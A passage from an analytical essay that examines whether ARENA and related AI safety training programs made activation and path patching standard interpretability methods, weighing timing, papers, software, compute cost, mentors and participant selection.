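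The exercises also reach many people who never attend ARENA. O'Rourke and McDougall counted more than 2,800 unique visitors to the exercise site by 2023, about 25 times the number who attended those four later runs, though no one knows how many of the visitors reached the patching exercises. Nanda had shared the material on Twitter, and Olah had passed it on. In Nanda's MATS group that year, 6 of 15 people ranked ARENA's material among the three most helpful resources in their training phase.

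Other programs have since built on the same curriculum:

- A Finnish bootcamp for 12 people spent five weeks on remote lessons based on it and one week on research together, as its organizers describe in Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp's *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*.
- An Oxford group offered a compressed version lasting two weeks, according to OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2*.
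- An Australian program uses ARENA's material in a 14-week, part-time course, which TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes as a way to reach people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for months.

Students in these programs may never meet ARENA's staff, but they can still start with the same example and the same library.

Many of the same people also work in both training and research, including Nanda, Conmy, McDougall and Bloom. ARENA reports that its graduates have worked at Anthropic and at the safety organizations Apollo Research and METR. A method these people teach is more likely to spread through shared code, mentoring and advice.

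According to O'Rourke and McDougall, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted ARENA right after its second run to ask which participants looked most promising. One participant joined an evaluations team at OpenAI, and another reached the final interviews for an engineering job at Google DeepMind. These outcomes show that ARENA could help people get hired, but not that it changed how researchers study circuits. An evaluations team mostly tests what models do, so its members may have little use for patching.

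### The case from timing

Patching had already spread before ARENA could have had much effect:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Vig and colleagues, and separately Geiger and colleagues, swap activations in language models |
| February 2022 | The ROME paper appears, with causal tracing |
| November 2022 | The IOI paper appears, with path patching |
| May–June 2023 | ARENA holds its second run |
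| September 2023 | Zhang and Nanda call activation patching a standard technique |
| April 2025 | The first of the four runs with 110 participants begins |

ARENA's second run ended less than three months before Zhang and Nanda made that judgment. Few of its graduates could have finished a research project by then, let alone influenced anyone else's research. All 110 participants came at least 19 months later.

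Patching was clearly in use well beyond IOI by 2023. Zhang and Nanda cite two projects that traced how models recall facts and three that mapped circuits, all of which relied on patching or a variant of it. They also test their recommendations on tasks from other recent papers, including one where a model completes Python documentation and one where it predicts a later year.

Nanda was not a neutral observer, which weakens this argument. He had been teaching activation patching since 2022, and a teacher can easily see his own method as standard, so the five projects are better evidence than the label.

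The timing also counts against ARENA more than against training in general. Redwood's bootcamp and Nanda's notebook both came before ARENA's IOI exercises, and MATS had been bringing people into the field since 2021. Training more broadly could have helped patching spread between 2022 and 2023, although Vig, Geiger and their colleagues did not need it.

Timing can show that ARENA didn't make patching standard in the first place, but it can't show whether ARENA has helped keep it standard. Without the exercises, new researchers might have moved to other methods sooner, or they might have learned patching from papers anyway.

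Training could also have influenced how people patch. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda found that papers tended to differ in how they corrupted prompts and scored results. ARENA's students were already learning to use matched prompts and the logit difference. The six papers from 2026 all use a second prompt, but they don't agree on the score. Their shared use of a second prompt is weak evidence of ARENA's influence, because Wang and colleagues had used matched prompts before ARENA, and Zhang and Nanda recommended them in a widely read paper.

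### Papers and software

The most obvious alternative explanation is that researchers learned patching from influential papers. The deductive reasoning study follows Wang and colleagues' version of path patching, and the rhyme study cites both Wang and Goldowsky-Dill. A competent programmer can implement either method from the published description.

Path patching offers a rough way to compare how much researchers learned from papers and from courses. Both activation patching and path patching have influential papers, but students are more likely to practice activation patching. If most researchers learned their methods from exercises, path patching should be rare. If they learned mainly from papers, the two methods should be closer in use. Three of the six papers in the sample use path patching as a main method. Six papers can't establish how common it is, and some of the researchers may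 have learned it from the harder half of ARENA's notebook. But researchers evidently still use path patching, though most courses give it little time.

Learning from a paper may also lead to small differences in method. In the deductive reasoning study, the formula for the receiving head's new value fixes only the sending head's output, whereas Wang and colleagues' version also fixes the other heads. The study's score for a pair of heads can therefore include signals that travel through a third head. Students who write the function in ARENA's notebook might catch a difference like this because they can compare their results with a published plot.

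Software helps explain why patching is convenient. Many newer models make several attention heads share the same keys and values, which makes it harder to change one head at a time. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* avoids this by patching each head's output before the model combines it with the others. TransformerLens also makes a separate copy of the shared weights for each head. Someone writing the code from scratch would have to handle these details.

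However, easy-to-use software can't explain why researchers choose patching over every other method. TransformerLens also simplifies experiments such as setting a head to zero, replacing it with an average, or saving a model's activations for a probe. It probably leads researchers to use activation patching more than path patching, since a basic activation patch takes only a few lines of code.

The effect of software is also hard to separate from the effect of training, because ARENA's exercises grew out of Nanda's library and notebook. The exercises and the library make each other more useful.

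### Computing cost

Because the experiment takes only seven minutes on an ordinary processor, activation patching is practical for someone with no research budget. A student can notice a mistake, fix it and run everything again within an hour.

Path patching takes much more compute if a researcher tests every connection. The researchers who studied deductive reasoning avoided most of this by testing only the heads they had already found to matter. With 20 such heads, there would be at most 190 pairs, compared with 9,504 in all of GPT-2 small. In the rhyme study, the researchers used even less compute to narrow the search, by looking at where the heads attend. The compute required therefore helps explain why researchers usually use another method before path patching.

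Low compute use is a weaker explanation for choosing patching over a probe, because probes usually need little compute too. A researcher can save the activations once and train many small classifiers on them. The better reason to choose patching is that it gives causal evidence.

Cost may also have influenced both the courses and the research. O'Rourke and McDougall write that interpretability suits newcomers because it gives quick feedback, requires little computing power or background knowledge, and has many open problems. The same qualities make it attractive to researchers with small budgets. Patching could therefore be popular in both courses and papers even if neither had influenced the other.

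### Mentors' taste

A mentor can change a fellow's method within a week, even though a course may keep the same exercise for years. Nanda's stream still recommended ARENA's IOI exercises in 2025. By 2026, some of its fellows had followed their mentor's interests and were studying written reasoning instead of a model's internals, although they could still do the same patching exercise.

This suggests that mentors influence which method a paper uses more than exercises do. The comparison is imperfect because the models changed at the same time. Written reasoning became a much more important subject once companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

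Mentors' influence is a rival explanation to training only if "training" means exercises alone. If the term also covers fellowships such as MATS, whose main feature is guidance from a mentor, then that influence is one of the main ways training works.

A fellow who arrives knowing how to patch may also suggest it to a mentor who has never used it. Papers rarely record who proposed a method, so this influence is almost impossible for outsiders to detect.

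### Selection

People who choose an AI safety program may already be more likely than other researchers to use patching. If so, graduates would use it more than other researchers even if the program taught them nothing.

After its January 2026 run, ARENA said it advertises in fairly narrow channels to reach people who already know something about AI safety. According to ARENA, its spring 2025 selection favored applicants who had engaged substantially with the technical side of the field.

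Many participants were already working in AI safety when they arrived:

| Run | Participants | Already in AI safety research, work or fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 8 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | 3 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 8 |

That is 19 of 83 people, or almost a quarter. ARENA also reports that six people in the mid-2026 group had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety by the end of the course. All six had received their offers before the first day, so the course didn't get them hired, though it may have made them better at those jobs.

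MATS selects for relevant experience even more explicitly. For the empirical track of its summer 2026 program, MATS gave applicants a score based half on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It then reduced the research part for people whose experience was less relevant to the streams they wanted:

score = 0.50 · (research · relevance) + 0.35 · technical + 0.15 · soft skills

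Relevance was scored as 1 for directly related experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant with 8 out of 10 in every category would score 8.0 with directly related experience but only 6.4 with distant experience. About 600 of the roughly 2,200 applicants reached the final stage. In an interpretability stream, this scoring favors applicants with directly related experience, who may already know how to patch.

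Selection can't fully explain why graduates use patching. Before the course, ARENA's participants rated their confidence in identifying circuits at only about 4 out of 10, so most of them apparently had a lot left to learn. But because of selection, a simple count of graduates who use patching would exaggerate the course's effect.

The Oxford bootcamp could provide a better test, because OAISI looked for applicants who were not yet familiar with mechanistic interpretability. Graduates who later used patching would be less likely to have learned it beforehand. But they still chose to apply, so a fair comparison would need similar applicants who didn't get a place.
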